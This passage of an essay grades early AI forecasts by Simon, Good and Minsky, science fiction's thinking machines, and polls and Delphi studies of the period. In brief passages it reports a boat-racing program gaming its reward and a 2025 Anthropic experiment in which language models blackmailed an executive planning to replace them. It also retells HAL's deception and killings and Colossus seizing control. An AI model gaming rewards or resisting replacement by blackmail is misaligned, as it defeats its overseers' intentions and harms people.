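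If Minsky said this, it is the worst forecast of the period. Eight years from 1970 is 1978, so the ratio would be at least 7 (56 divided by 8). But Minsky denied saying it as soon as he saw it in print. The AI historians Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier both report that he wrote a rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he said the quotation was "made up".

Other people in the story back him up. Bertram Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, told McCorduck that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. He said Darrach described seeing Shakey hurry from office to office, though the laboratory was changing computers during Darrach's visit and never showed him a demonstration. Muehlhauser points out errors that anyone can check. Darrach misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that Shakey could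 explore the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, but according to Crevier it could barely navigate a straight corridor.

Some evidence also supports Darrach's account. He wrote that he had checked the prophecy with other researchers, that many thought it a little wishful, and that "give us 15 years" was a common reply. If he had invented the quotation, he would have had little reason to invent colleagues who disagreed with it. Minsky was an optimist, as his 1967 forecast shows, and he could have said something careless in conversation. The misspelled name is also weak evidence that Darrach made up the quotation.

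Minsky later recalled agreeing with John McCarthy, who used to say that an intelligent system would take from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser looked for early evidence of this view and found none from McCarthy before 1977 or from Minsky before 1981. By then the field had become more cautious, and Minsky may have remembered his later opinion as his earlier one.

The denials are stronger evidence than the article, mainly because Raphael was there and described the same kind of fabrication. The quotation also fits badly with what Minsky had signed three years earlier. It would have moved his deadline from the 1990s to the 1970s, though no new machine justified the change. Muehlhauser didn't find a surviving copy of the rebuttal, which might show whether Minsky denied the whole remark or only its wording. Until someone finds one, the quotation shouldn't count against him.

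### Good's dates

I. J. Good was a British mathematician who broke codes with Turing during the Second World War. His record is unusually informative because he gave four dates for roughly the same event over eleven years.

In a 1959 report, Good first estimated that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which put its arrival between about 1972 and 1989. He thought a sufficiently capable machine, perhaps costing $100 million, could then design a better one. He expected an "explosion" to follow, after which machines would take over all the problems of science and nobody would need to work.

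Good's 20-year estimate applied only if someone built a "really useful" artificial brain within a century, by 2059, which he thought more likely than not. Whether one already exists depends on what "really useful" means. Millions of people find language models useful, and a scorer who accepts GPT-4 gets a ratio of 3.2. But Good had in mind a machine that could take over the design of its successor, and people still direct that work in 2026, though programs do a growing share of it.

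In 1962 Good argued that the hard part of building an intelligent machine would be matching the inborn intelligence of a lizard, an animal "totally unable to play draughts". His reason was that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years to develop the human form. A machine equal to a baby would cost many times more than one equal to a lizard, and a baby Newton only a little more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design something better. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978, at a cost of about $500 million (10<sup>8.7</sup> dollars), give or take a factor of ten.

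The argument is ingenious, but how long evolution took to produce an ability is a poor guide to how hard engineers will find it. Machines acquired abilities in nearly the opposite order. Samuel's program was already beating him at draughts, and machines went on to play chess, pass for human in conversation and prove theorems before anyone had built one that could do what a lizard does. Good also gave no reason why the work should take sixteen years rather than sixty.

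Good's best-known forecast is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which grew out of talks he had given since October 1962. The paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

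Good also said that they would have to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both before they could build it. The longest part of his paper, about twenty pages, develops an idea of the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb into a theory of how groups of nerve cells store memories and meanings. So the forecast depended on a scientific theory that nobody had yet confirmed, the kind of dependence Popper warned about.

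The end of the century was 35 years away in 1965, and 61 years have now passed:

$$\frac{2026 - 1965}{2000 - 1965} = \frac{61}{35} \approx 1.7$$

This is a minimum if no ultraintelligent machine exists, which is the more plausible view because Good's definition is so demanding. The machine must far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, so it doesn't qualify if a clever person can keep up with it at even one. In 2026, no one can keep up with machines at chess, but people are still better at noticing when a long project has gone off course.

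In 1962 Good's best guess for machine intelligence was 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not by 2000. The later date does not necessarily mean he had lost confidence, because someone who expects machine intelligence in 1978 should also think it more likely than not by 2000. His forecast changed more clearly in 1970, when he gave a new best guess of about 1994, plus or minus ten years. That was sixteen years later than his best guess from eight years before, and the latest year in the new range, 2004, has also passed.

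### The scores

The table leaves out the *Life* quotation and the forecasts with no date.

| Forecast | Made in | Stated date | Outcome by late 2026 | Year met | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell: computer beats the chess champion | 1957 | 1967 | late | 1997 | 4.0 |
| Simon and Newell: important new theorem | 1957 | 1967 | late, or still open on a strict reading | 1996 or not yet | 3.9, or at least 6.9 |
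| Simon and Newell: music that critics value | 1957 | 1967 | probably late | no agreed year, perhaps 1997 | about 4 |
| Simon and Newell: most psychological theories as programs | 1957 | 1967 | wrong in direction | never | none |
| Good: really useful artificial brain | 1959 | 1979 (1972 to 1989) | late or still open | 2023 or not yet | 3.2, or at least 3.4 |
| Simon: any work a man can do | 1960 | 1980 | still open | not yet | at least 3.3 |
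| Good: explosion in science led by machines | 1962 | 1978 | still open | not yet | at least 4.0 |
| Good: ultraintelligent machine | 1965 | by 2000 | still open | not yet | at least 1.7 |
| Minsky: artificial intelligence substantially solved | 1967 | 1992 to 1997 | late or still open | 2023 or not yet | about 2 or more |
| Good: ultraintelligent machine | 1970 | 1994 (1984 to 2004) | still open | not yet | at least 2.3 |

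The forecasts with the best claim to have come true late are about single feats, a chess match and a theorem. Most of those still open require a machine that can do everything in some very wide class, so one missing ability keeps them open. Simon's is still open because machines can't do plumbing, for instance, however well they do at mathematics. The psychology forecast is different because it was about what a profession would come to believe, which better machines could make more likely but couldn't bring about.

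Averaging the last column would be a mistake, because several of the figures are only minimums and four of the ten rows belong to Good. If an ultraintelligent machine appeared in 2035 and the intelligence explosion followed at once, his 1962 forecast would have a ratio of 4.6 and his 1965 forecast a ratio of 2, even though he made both within three years and quite possibly hadn't changed his mind.

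## What did science fiction writers of the 1950s and 1960s get right about thinking machines?

Simon and Good meant their dates as forecasts, but a novelist who puts a robot nursemaid in 1998 may only need a date for the story. Authors don't have to believe that the events of their stories will happen, or even that they could, so a wrong date in a novel isn't a failed forecast. Isaac Asimov, the American author of many of the best-known robot stories, denied that he could predict the future. Big Issue retells his example, a short story called *Everest* in which he predicted that no one would ever climb the mountain. It was published seven months after Hillary and Tenzing reached the summit.

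Scientific American's *What a Science Fiction Writer Knows about Predicting the Future* argues that all prediction is ultimately guesswork, and that science fiction writers, unlike futurologists, admit it. This is a little kind to novelists, who can take credit for correct predictions and dismiss wrong ones as fiction. It is fairer to score only the predictions they made in non-fiction, and to compare their stories with the machines of 2026 just to see what they were able to imagine.

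### Six sets of machines

| Work | When it takes place | What the machines can do | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov, *I, Robot* (1950) | late 1990s to 2050s | robots mind children, work on other planets and obey three built-in laws | fluent conversation, but no robot that a parent could leave in charge of a child |
| Asimov, the Multivac stories (from 1955) | 2008 in "Franchise", 2061 in "The Last Question" | one government computer answers questions in plain English and works out an election from a single voter | computers answer questions in plain English; elections still need all the voters |
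| Robert Heinlein, *The Door into Summer* (1957) | 1970 and 2000–01 | one robot cleans floors, another does most housework, and a machine makes engineering drawings | robot vacuum cleaners and computer-aided design are ordinary; general housework robots are prototypes and early products |
| Heinlein, *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) | 2075–76 | the computer that runs the Moon's services wakes up, makes jokes and appears on video as an invented man | jokes and convincing video of invented people; no agreement that any machine is conscious |
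| D. F. Jones, *Colossus* (1966) | a near future | a sealed American defence computer controls the missiles, joins its Soviet counterpart and takes over the world | armed forces use AI, but no government is known to have given a computer sole control of nuclear weapons |
| Stanley Kubrick and Arthur C. Clarke, *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | 2001 | HAL talks, sees, plays chess, reads lips and runs a spaceship | nearly all of these abilities, but no ship with a crew on its way to Jupiter |

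Multivac, Colossus, HAL and Heinlein's lunar computer, Mike, have no bodies of their own. They have aged better than the robots because they mostly talk, calculate and plan. The clearest success in the table is that all six works have people talking or writing to machines in ordinary language, at a time when real users punched cards. This was also convenient for the writers, because it made dialogue with the machines easier to write.

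### One giant machine

Most of these computers are enormous. In "Franchise", Multivac is half a mile long and three storeys high, and in another story it fills Washington. Asimov modelled the name Multivac on UNIVAC, which he took to mean a computer with one vacuum tube, and he assumed that a more powerful machine would have more tubes. In the 1950s, building a better computer did seem to mean building a bigger one. Asimov did think of miniaturisation, but in "The Last Question" (1956) a computer fits inside a spaceship only after people have begun to settle other stars.

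This looked clearly wrong for about forty years, as computers shrank to the size of a desk and then a pocket, but it looks less clearly wrong in 2026. When people ask a language model a question on a phone, the phone usually sends it to a building full of processors, much as Asimov's characters used terminals to reach Multivac. Asimov didn't foresee that the phone would be a more powerful computer than any built in the 1950s, but he was roughly right that the answer would come from a large machine elsewhere.

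The writers were more clearly wrong about the number of machines. Multivac, Mike and Colossus are each the only machine of its kind in its country or world, and each belongs to a government. In 2026, several companies sell competing language models, and a single model holds a vast number of conversations at once, many of them about everyday matters such as homework and recipes.

They also tied each mind to one piece of hardware. Mike falls silent after a bombardment damages his circuits, and nobody restarts him on another machine. Turing's work implies that this would be possible, because another universal machine can run a copy of the same program. *2001* comes closest to this idea. Mission Control has an identical HAL on Earth, and the two computers disagree about whether a part is faulty.

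### A nursemaid that cannot speak

The first story in *I, Robot* is about Robbie, a robot made in 1996 who looks after a little girl called Gloria. He plays hide-and-seek with her, carries her on his shoulders and saves her from a tractor, but he can't speak. The only talking robot in the story is a museum exhibit, a roomful of wires and coils that can't move and breaks down when Gloria asks it about "a robot like you". A robot that can both walk and talk appears as a new invention a few years later in the book's timeline.

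Machines acquired these abilities in the opposite order. In 2026, a cheap phone can chat with a six-year-old for hours, but no robot can safely chase her round a garden. Engineers found movement and perception harder than reasoning, which almost nobody in the 1950s expected.

Heinlein made the same mistake in *The Door into Summer*, though he began more modestly. His hero's first product, Hired Girl, cleans floors without supervision and puts anything bigger than a pellet on a tray, so that a person can decide whether to keep it. Apart from the tray, this describes a robot vacuum cleaner very well, and the novel came out 45 years before the Roomba went on sale. But within the same year, 1970, the hero moves on to Flexible Frank, which can change a baby and wash dishes. In reality, that step has already taken more than two decades.

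### Orders that machines take too literally

Asimov's robots obey three laws. A robot may not harm a person or, by doing nothing, let a person come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. Most of the stories are about how the laws go wrong, although many people know them as a proposal for making robots safe.

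In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool, and he doesn't come back. The order was casual, so the second law pulls him towards the pool only weakly. His makers had strengthened the third law because he was expensive, so a danger near the pool pushes him away harder the closer he gets. He ends up circling the pool at the distance where the push equals the pull. One of the engineers breaks the deadlock by risking his life in the heat, which brings the first law into play. In another story, an irritated physicist tells a robot to go and lose itself, and it hides among 62 identical-looking robots.

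In 2016 researchers at OpenAI reported a real case that resembles "Runaround". They trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, which the game gave for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove round it in circles, crashing and catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players did. Speedy was stuck between two rules, whereas the program did very well at following the wrong one, but in both cases the people in charge had written down something other than what they wanted.

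Asimov deserves credit for this, because he worked out how a particular set of rules would fail. Jones deserves less, because his story of Colossus, a machine built to prevent war that does so by ruling everyone, is an old plot about wishes with a computer in place of the genie. A machine that works properly also gives a novelist very little to write about, so every author in the table would have written about trouble whether or not he expected any.

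### How much of HAL exists?

HAL was closer to a considered forecast than most fictional machines, because Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good both advised Kubrick on the film. In early 1997 the computer scientist David Stork published *HAL's Legacy*, in which specialists compared HAL's abilities with those of real computers. The date suited the subject, since in Clarke's novel HAL starts work in January 1997. (In the film it is 1992.)

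| What HAL does | Computers in early 1997 | Computers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| beats an astronaut at chess | could beat almost anyone except the world champion in a match | far stronger than any person |
| speaks in a natural voice | understandable, but obviously artificial | often hard to tell from a person |
| understands speech | dictation, with frequent corrections | transcribes ordinary conversation well |
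| discusses any subject | only in very narrow fields | yes, with some confident mistakes |
| recognises a colleague in a pencil sketch | matched photographs of faces under good conditions | identifies faces and describes drawings |
| reads lips | small vocabularies, mainly as an aid to sound | better than professionals on some tests |
| notices that someone is upset | early research | often, from words or voice |
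| runs a ship and plans ahead for its crew | separate programs for separate jobs | much automation, but people keep charge of long missions |

In 1997, chess was the ability that computers had come closest to matching, and a few months later Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Computers were furthest behind in language and common sense. Language models have since closed most of that gap, so a phone now has most of the abilities that a 1997 audit found computers lacked.

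Lip-reading seemed one of the least likely predictions. In 2016 a program from Oxford University and Google DeepMind correctly read about 47 per cent of the words in silent clips of BBC television, while a professional lip-reader managed about 12 per cent with similar clips. HAL had a harder job because he saw the two astronauts from the side and through a window.

Clarke's description of HAL's brain has held up especially well. In the novel, researchers learn in the 1980s to grow artificial brains automatically, as neural networks that develop through a learning programme. The details of any such brain are far too complex for people to understand. Companies make language models in much this way, and the main complaint about them is that people can't understand how they work. When the novel came out in 1968, most AI researchers were writing logic-based programs, which don't fit this description.

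The other is how HAL gets things wrong. He says that no computer of his series has ever made a mistake, announces that a working part is about to fail, and blames the discrepancy on human error. Users of language models will recognise the fluent, confident wrong answer, but not the perfect record, which Clarke and Kubrick seem to have borrowed from the reputation of calculators.

HAL then kills most of the crew. Clarke explains in the novel that HAL had orders to hide the mission's purpose from the astronauts, which conflicted with his basic function of handling information without concealing it. In an experiment that the AI company Anthropic published in 2025, language models working as a fictional firm's email assistant often blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, so the experiment is evidence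 that such behaviour is possible, but not that it is common.

### Asimov on the year 2014

In August 1964, after visiting the New York World's Fair, Asimov forecast what a fair would be like fifty years later, with the caveat "I don't know, but I can guess". In *Visit to the World's Fair of 2014* (Asimov, 1964), he wrote that robots would exist but be "neither common nor very good". IBM might exhibit a robot housemaid that was large, clumsy and slow but could tidy, clean and work appliances. Visitors would throw rubbish on the floor to watch it sort the pieces into "throw away" and "set aside".

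Asimov's forecast about robots was quite accurate. In 2010 a research robot at Berkeley could fold towels, but it took more than twenty minutes to fold each one. He missed the small robots that do a single job, which were on sale all over the world by 2014. Scientific American (2014) was too generous in giving him credit for "single-duty household robots", and also for the widespread use of nuclear power. He had said that fission would supply well over half of humanity's power, and in 2014 it supplied about a tenth of the world's electricity.

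Gizmodo finds Asimov's modest sentence about robots surprising at first, but thinks the details that follow show how wildly optimistic people were in the early 1960s. That seems harsh, since a clumsy prototype at a trade fair is about what existed in 2014. Asimov's forecast was much better than his reason for it. He had seen IBM's computers translate Russian into English at the 1964 fair, and asked what might not be possible in fifty years "if machines are that smart today". Simon had also extrapolated from a few impressive demonstrations, but he allowed ten years instead of fifty.

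Asimov was also careful about cars, writing only that "much effort" would go into designing vehicles with robot brains that could drive themselves to a chosen destination. That was true in 2014, and by 2026 driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several cities.

His worst predictions were about how machines would affect people. By 2014, he wrote, there would be few routine jobs that a machine couldn't do better than a person, and mankind would have become "largely a race of machine tenders". All high-school students would master binary arithmetic and computer languages. Boredom would be so widespread that psychiatry would be the most important branch of medicine, and "work" would be the most glorious word in the language. None of this had happened by 2014. The forecast about routine jobs may turn out to be wrong only in timing, at least for office work. But it depended on capable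 robots, and he had just said that robots would not be common or very good by then.

### Clarke on machines that outthink their makers

A month after Asimov's article appeared, Clarke gave the BBC talk in which he warned that a true forecast would sound absurd. *A British sci-fi writer correctly predicted almost everything about modern living* (Thier, 2024) quotes the talk's forecast about machine intelligence. Clarke predicted that the most intelligent inhabitants of the future world would be machines, which would "start to think" and eventually "completely outthink their makers". He said that human evolution was nearly over and that mechanical evolution would be thousands of times faster. He didn't find this depressing, because people had replaced the Neanderthals and presumed themselves to be an improvement.

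This is close to what Good was saying at about the same time, but Good gave dates and Clarke said "eventually". Without a date, nobody can show that Clarke was wrong, and he gets no credit for timing if he turns out to be right. Thier's headline is much too generous, since in the same talk Clarke expected people to stop commuting.

Clarke made a more definite prediction in his 1986 book *July 20, 2019*, writing that by 2019 AI would "be flirting with the beginnings of human-level abilities". If GPT-4 met that description in 2023, the prediction took 37 years to come true instead of 33, a delay ratio of 1.1, which is far better than Simon and Newell's. But "flirting with the beginnings" is a very easy standard to meet, and Clarke had watched thirty years of disappointments before he wrote it.

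### Hundreds of forecasts, graded

Examples like these can mislead, because anyone can pick the ones that suit an argument. In 2022 the consultancy Arb Research tried to grade every prediction it could find by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, the "Big Three" of science fiction. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had asked for the study. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and people kept replying that nobody can predict that far ahead. He chose these three because he wanted forecasters who had thought about technology but weren't famous for being right.

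Arb used only their non-fiction. Karnofsky writes in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that it collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three men's non-fiction. Researchers searched these for predictions by matching word patterns and by reading. They and hired workers then graded each prediction 2 if it was clearly right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was clearly wrong. They also rated difficulty from 1, for something generally known at the time, to 5, for a forecast with no trend to go on. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually assumed the average time span of the same author's dated ones.

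The numbers in Arb's file on Clarke fit this formula:

$$\text{score} = \log_{10}(\text{years ahead}) \times \text{relevance} \times \frac{\text{difficulty}}{5} \times \frac{\text{grade}}{2}$$

Relevance is 1 for a forecast only about technology, 0.66 if it also involves the economy and 0.33 if it involves culture. Clarke's forecast about human-level AI was for 33 years ahead, had a difficulty of 3 and got a grade of 1. Its score is therefore 1.52 × 1 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.46, and would have been only 0.91 with full marks for accuracy. The three authors' average scores were low, but under this formula they would have been fairly low even if every forecast had come true, unless the forecasts were very daring.

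Karnofsky looked only at forecasts for at least 30 years ahead and left near misses out of his percentages. The last column below includes them as failures.

| Technology forecasts, 30 years or more ahead | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out near misses | Right, counting near misses as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 | 4 | 8 | 73% | 48% |
| Clarke | 85 | 82 | 29 | 51% | 43% |
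| Heinlein | 14 | 20 | 6 | 41% | 35% |

Asimov's 73 per cent comes from only fifteen clear results. Even if those were a random sample of his forecasts, his true rate could be from about 45 to 92 per cent. His rate falls to 44 per cent, slightly below Clarke's, when forecasts about the economy and culture are included. Heinlein got one of the difficult forecasts right and sixteen wrong.

### Is that record "fine"?

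Karnofsky finds Asimov quite impressive as a forecaster, Clarke solid and Heinlein unserious, and calls their combined record mediocre but not hopeless. He admits that there is no benchmark for a good record, so readers have to look at the predictions and judge how hard they were. Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022), similarly concludes that the forecasts "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

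Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* cites a dissenting analysis by the programmer Dan Luu, who thinks this kind of scoring flatters the forecasters. Luu argues that near misses should count as misses. Leaving them out raises Asimov's result for technology from 48 to 73 per cent. He also thinks a statement that something "may well" happen shouldn't count as a success, because it can't be false, and that a statement that an existing trend will go a bit further shouldn't count either. He adds that success rates for vague forecasts can't be compared with those for precise ones.

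Arb's file on Clarke supports much of this. Arb gave full marks to the statement that people should start worrying about "a higher level of values" for military robots, but noted that it was "almost too vague to mean anything". It also gave full marks to a passage from *Profiles of the Future* as a prediction of 3D printing. In that passage, Clarke says that machines may one day organise solid matter "from the atoms upwards", which no 3D printer does.

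Arb graded some of Clarke's other predictions harshly. He wrote in 1960 that surgeons would certainly one day be able to operate a world away from their patients. He gave no date, but Arb assumed 1997 and marked him wrong, commenting that remote surgery is rare. In 2001 surgeons in New York removed the gall bladder of a patient in Strasbourg. Arb also failed a line from 1986 about engineers working on "computers that program computers", which would force thousands of programmers to retrain. That was wrong as a forecast for 2019, but by 2026 programmers commonly used software that wrote code for them, so Clarke now appears to have expected the change too early.

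The separation of fiction from non-fiction isn't complete. One of Clarke's failed predictions for 2019 is a sentence about a woman called Halley Archer, who "began antideath hormone therapy in 2002, at 92". He published it in 1986, so she must be an invented character, and Arb may have marked him wrong for something he never expected to happen.

Luu's objections matter more than these cases because most of them shift the results in the same direction, but they still leave the record mediocre rather than hopeless. Even if every near miss counts as a failure, Clarke was right about technology 43 per cent of the time, close to the 45 per cent that Albright's judges gave Kahn and Wiener. Removing predictions that were too vague or too safe would lower Clarke's figure further, but nobody has regraded the whole list on that basis.

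Graders also disagree with one another. Spicer had a language model find and grade the predictions in one of Asimov's articles, and it gave the same grade as Arb to seven of the ten predictions that matched Arb's. He had adjusted his instructions to bring the model closer to Arb's grades, so two independent graders might agree less often. In 1997 the critic Justin Rye judged Heinlein's forecasts for 2000 laughably inaccurate, but the novelist John C. Wright, reviewing the same list in *Robert Heinlein's famous predictions*, found them "both bold and accurate".

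Heinlein forecast that a giant radar net, run by an electronic "brain", would control every aircraft on the continent. Arb originally marked this as correct, apparently because planes have autopilots. A reader objected that Heinlein meant central control by computer, and Arb agreed to change the grade to ambiguous. The reader thought it should be a plain miss, and he was right, because human controllers still direct air traffic in 2026, with a great deal of help from many separate computers.

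## Were the optimists typical, and did the sceptics do better?

Four men made the ten dated forecasts in the last table, and none came true on time. They don't show what the rest of the field expected. According to Muehlhauser, the great majority of early AI publications contain nothing about how fast their authors expected progress towards human-level machine intelligence. He sorted a collection of 65 individual forecasts and found only 5 by the earliest AI scientists, all from before 1971. Another 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012.

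Published predictions are subject to selection bias. Researchers who expect a thinking machine in ten years have something to announce, and journalists will print it, while those who expect one in a hundred years, or have no idea when, usually write about something else. Later readers therefore find mostly early dates and may conclude that every researcher was optimistic.

But the researchers who published no forecasts could have included optimists as well as doubters. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that John McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Muehlhauser found no estimate by McCarthy himself from that time.

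### Sixty-seven computer scientists in 1972

A poll avoids this problem because it includes people who would never have published a date. In the earliest known poll on the subject, from 1972, sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence estimated how long it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of a human adult. Michie (1973) printed the results as a graph in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*.

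In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom read five values off the graph and labelled them percentages. The values add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people. The ratios below assume that no machine meets the description as of late 2026.

| Answer | People | Share | Year implied | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 | 0% | 1977 | none |
| 10 years | 1 | 2% | 1982 | at least 5.4 |
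| 20 years | 17 | 27% | 1992 | at least 2.7 |
| 50 years | 19 | 31% | 2022 | at least 1.1 |
| more than 50 years | 25 | 40% | after 2022 | none yet |

Muehlhauser gives slightly different shares, with 27 per cent for 20 years or less, 32 per cent for 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent for longer. By either count, about seven in ten expected to wait more than 20 years. The median answer was 50 years, which is almost exactly right if GPT-4 reached the adult human level in 2023.

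Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that respondents seem to have had only five answers to choose from, so someone who expected 35 years might have rounded up to 50. If the 19 people in that row held views spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median would be about 40 years and the delay ratio at least 1.35. That is still far better than Simon and Newell's ratio of 4 for chess. Grace notes that almost every later survey had a shorter median wait, of 30 to 40 years. The experts Müller and Bostrom polled in 2012 and 2013 gave an even chance by 2040, less than 30 years ahead.

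Selective publication could also strongly skew the record. Suppose that 9 of the 18 people who expected success within 20 years had published a date, and only 2 of the other 44 had. A later reader would find eleven forecasts, 82 per cent of them predicting success within 20 years, although only 29 per cent of the group expected it. These publication rates are invented, but the number of forecasts is realistic, since Grace counts just eleven other forecasts from before 1980 in the collection that she compared with the poll.

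The main weakness of the poll is its date. By 1972, sixteen years after Dartmouth, disappointments may already have lowered expectations, so the answers can't show what the same people would have said in 1960. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* adds that Michie explained little about the method and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

Other documents from the time have the same cautious tone. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, described machines as "still remote" from human thought. A memo in McCarthy's computer files, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), predicted that machines would "ultimately" be capable of any human intellectual task, but gave no year.

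These people were cautious about dates, but many still took ideas that sounded fantastic seriously. When asked in the poll about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, about half of those who replied called it negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

### Two group estimates from the early 1960s

No similar poll exists for the years when Simon and Good made their forecasts, but there are two estimates from groups. J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist and computer scientist, reported one in his 1960 paper "Man-Computer Symbiosis". A study group on the Air Force's research needs had estimated that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking or problem solving of military significance.

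Licklider was more interested in the time before that. He expected people and computers to work as partners, with people setting the goals, forming the hypotheses and judging the results while machines did the routine work. He allowed five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, then added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

The Air Force estimate is hard to score because "much thinking" has no clear threshold. Counting the planning software that American forces used to organise transport for the 1991 Gulf War would give a ratio of about 1.6, but people were running that software. If a scorer requires a machine to work alone and accepts nothing before the language models of 2023, the ratio is about 3.2. Licklider's own range is so wide that almost any outcome would fall inside it, so he deserves little credit for its accuracy. His description of the partnership was the better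 forecast, since it fits the way many people in 2026 use a language model to write a program or a report.

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, produced the other estimate. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, used what RAND called the Delphi technique. Experts filled in questionnaires separately, saw a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answered again. This was meant to stop persuasive or senior people from swaying the group. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people. Of the 82 who replied, 35 were RAND staff. Six panels, including one on automation, each went through four rounds about two months apart.

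For some questions the experts gave the probability that an event would first happen in each of several periods. Gordon and Helmer used these to work out the year by which each expert thought the chance would reach 50 per cent, and then took the median. The median could change a lot between rounds, though it looks precise. For the widespread use of drugs to control personality, it was 2050 in one round and 2000 in the next, after Gordon and Helmer had sharpened the wording.

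The study's picture of the year 2000 included "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", a forecast that is hard to judge because it is so vague. One reasonable way to make it checkable is to require a machine that can read an intelligence test in ordinary English and score well on it. Language models could do this by about 2023, which means it took 59 years instead of the predicted 36, a ratio of 1.6. The forecast was too early, but by a much smaller ratio than Simon's forecasts.

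RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) is more favourable. It lists automatic translators, grammar assistants and robots that have replaced some workers among the study's successes, and a worldwide universal income among its failures. However, RAND was assessing its own study, and a list of what existed in 2020 gives little evidence of whether these technologies arrived when the panel expected.

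Neither group was as rash as Simon. The Air Force group predicted that machines would do "much" problem solving within twenty years, while Simon predicted in the same year that they would be able to do any kind of work by then. But both groups also predicted dates that were too early, so the bold individuals seem to have exaggerated a mistake that many informed people were making.

### Doubters inside the field

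Claude Shannon helped organise the Dartmouth meeting and was more careful than most of its attendees. At a panel discussion in 1961, he described a chart drawn by his friend Ed Moore, a mathematician. Moore had arranged scientists from those who saw computers as glorified slide rules to those who thought computers were already close to thinking, and had placed Shannon slightly closer to the second group.

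Shannon accepted that a universal machine with enough memory could in principle imitate the brain, if the brain is a machine. But somebody would first have to describe the brain exactly, which nobody could do, and the imitation might run very slowly. He suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages would need a different kind of computer, in which large groups of parts perform each function together and no single part has a simple job. This fairly describes the neural networks behind language models. These networks run on digital chips, but the chips do many operations at once, so he was partly right about the hardware too.

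In 1963 Shannon expected remarkable advances from heuristic programs within ten or twenty years. In 1973 Michie reported that one such program, DENDRAL, was better than chemists with doctorates at identifying certain classes of organic compounds. Shannon expected nothing spectacular from simulated nerve cells for a decade or two, and he was right, although the wait was nearly five decades. He thought the day when machines might become smarter than people and start to take over was "a long way in the future".

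John Pierce of Bell Labs, who spoke at the same 1961 event, told the audience that he was no expert on computers. The two most prominent optimists there, McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, failed to persuade him. McCarthy called Pierce's general picture of the subject "almost completely false". Minsky then offered to bet that an IBM 704, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. By the time he died in 2002, machines newer than the 704 could read print much faster than people.

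### What the sceptics claimed

The best-known critics went further than Shannon and Pierce. They mixed three kinds of claim, which the table separates: that the methods of the day would not work, that success was a long way off, and that machines could never succeed.

| Critic | The methods of the day | Dates | Impossibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel, 1960 | can't use general knowledge: right | no good automatic translation in the foreseeable future: right for about half a century | no imaginable program could do it: wrong |
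| Taube, 1961 | can't translate well: right | none | machines can't have intuition: wrong on any test of performance |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | can't cope with ambiguity and context: right | early optimism would fade: right; decent chess a long way off: partly right | digital computers can't become intelligent: looks wrong |
| Lighthill, 1973 | fail outside small, simplified problems: mostly right | little from general-purpose work in 25 years: mostly right | none for machines in general |

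Mortimer Taube, an American librarian, had the weakest case. He argued that Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out machine intelligence. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, and with rules that can be applied mechanically, contains statements that can be neither proved nor disproved within it. Muehlhauser replies that if the theorem doesn't stop a brain from being intelligent, it is not clear why it should stop a machine.

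The philosopher J. R. Lucas published a similar argument the same year. Armstrong and colleagues find that it tacitly assumes a working computer program behaves like an ideal logician. Real programs, like people, make mistakes and miss conclusions that follow from their information. Taube also seemed to argue that machines can't learn, while admitting that some programs had learned to play draughts. Muehlhauser gave up on Taube's book after four chapters.

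### The box in the pen

In 1951 MIT hired Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli logician, to work full time on machine translation. By 1960 he had concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was an unreasonable goal. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," in a story about a boy called John who looks for his toy box and is happy when he finds it.

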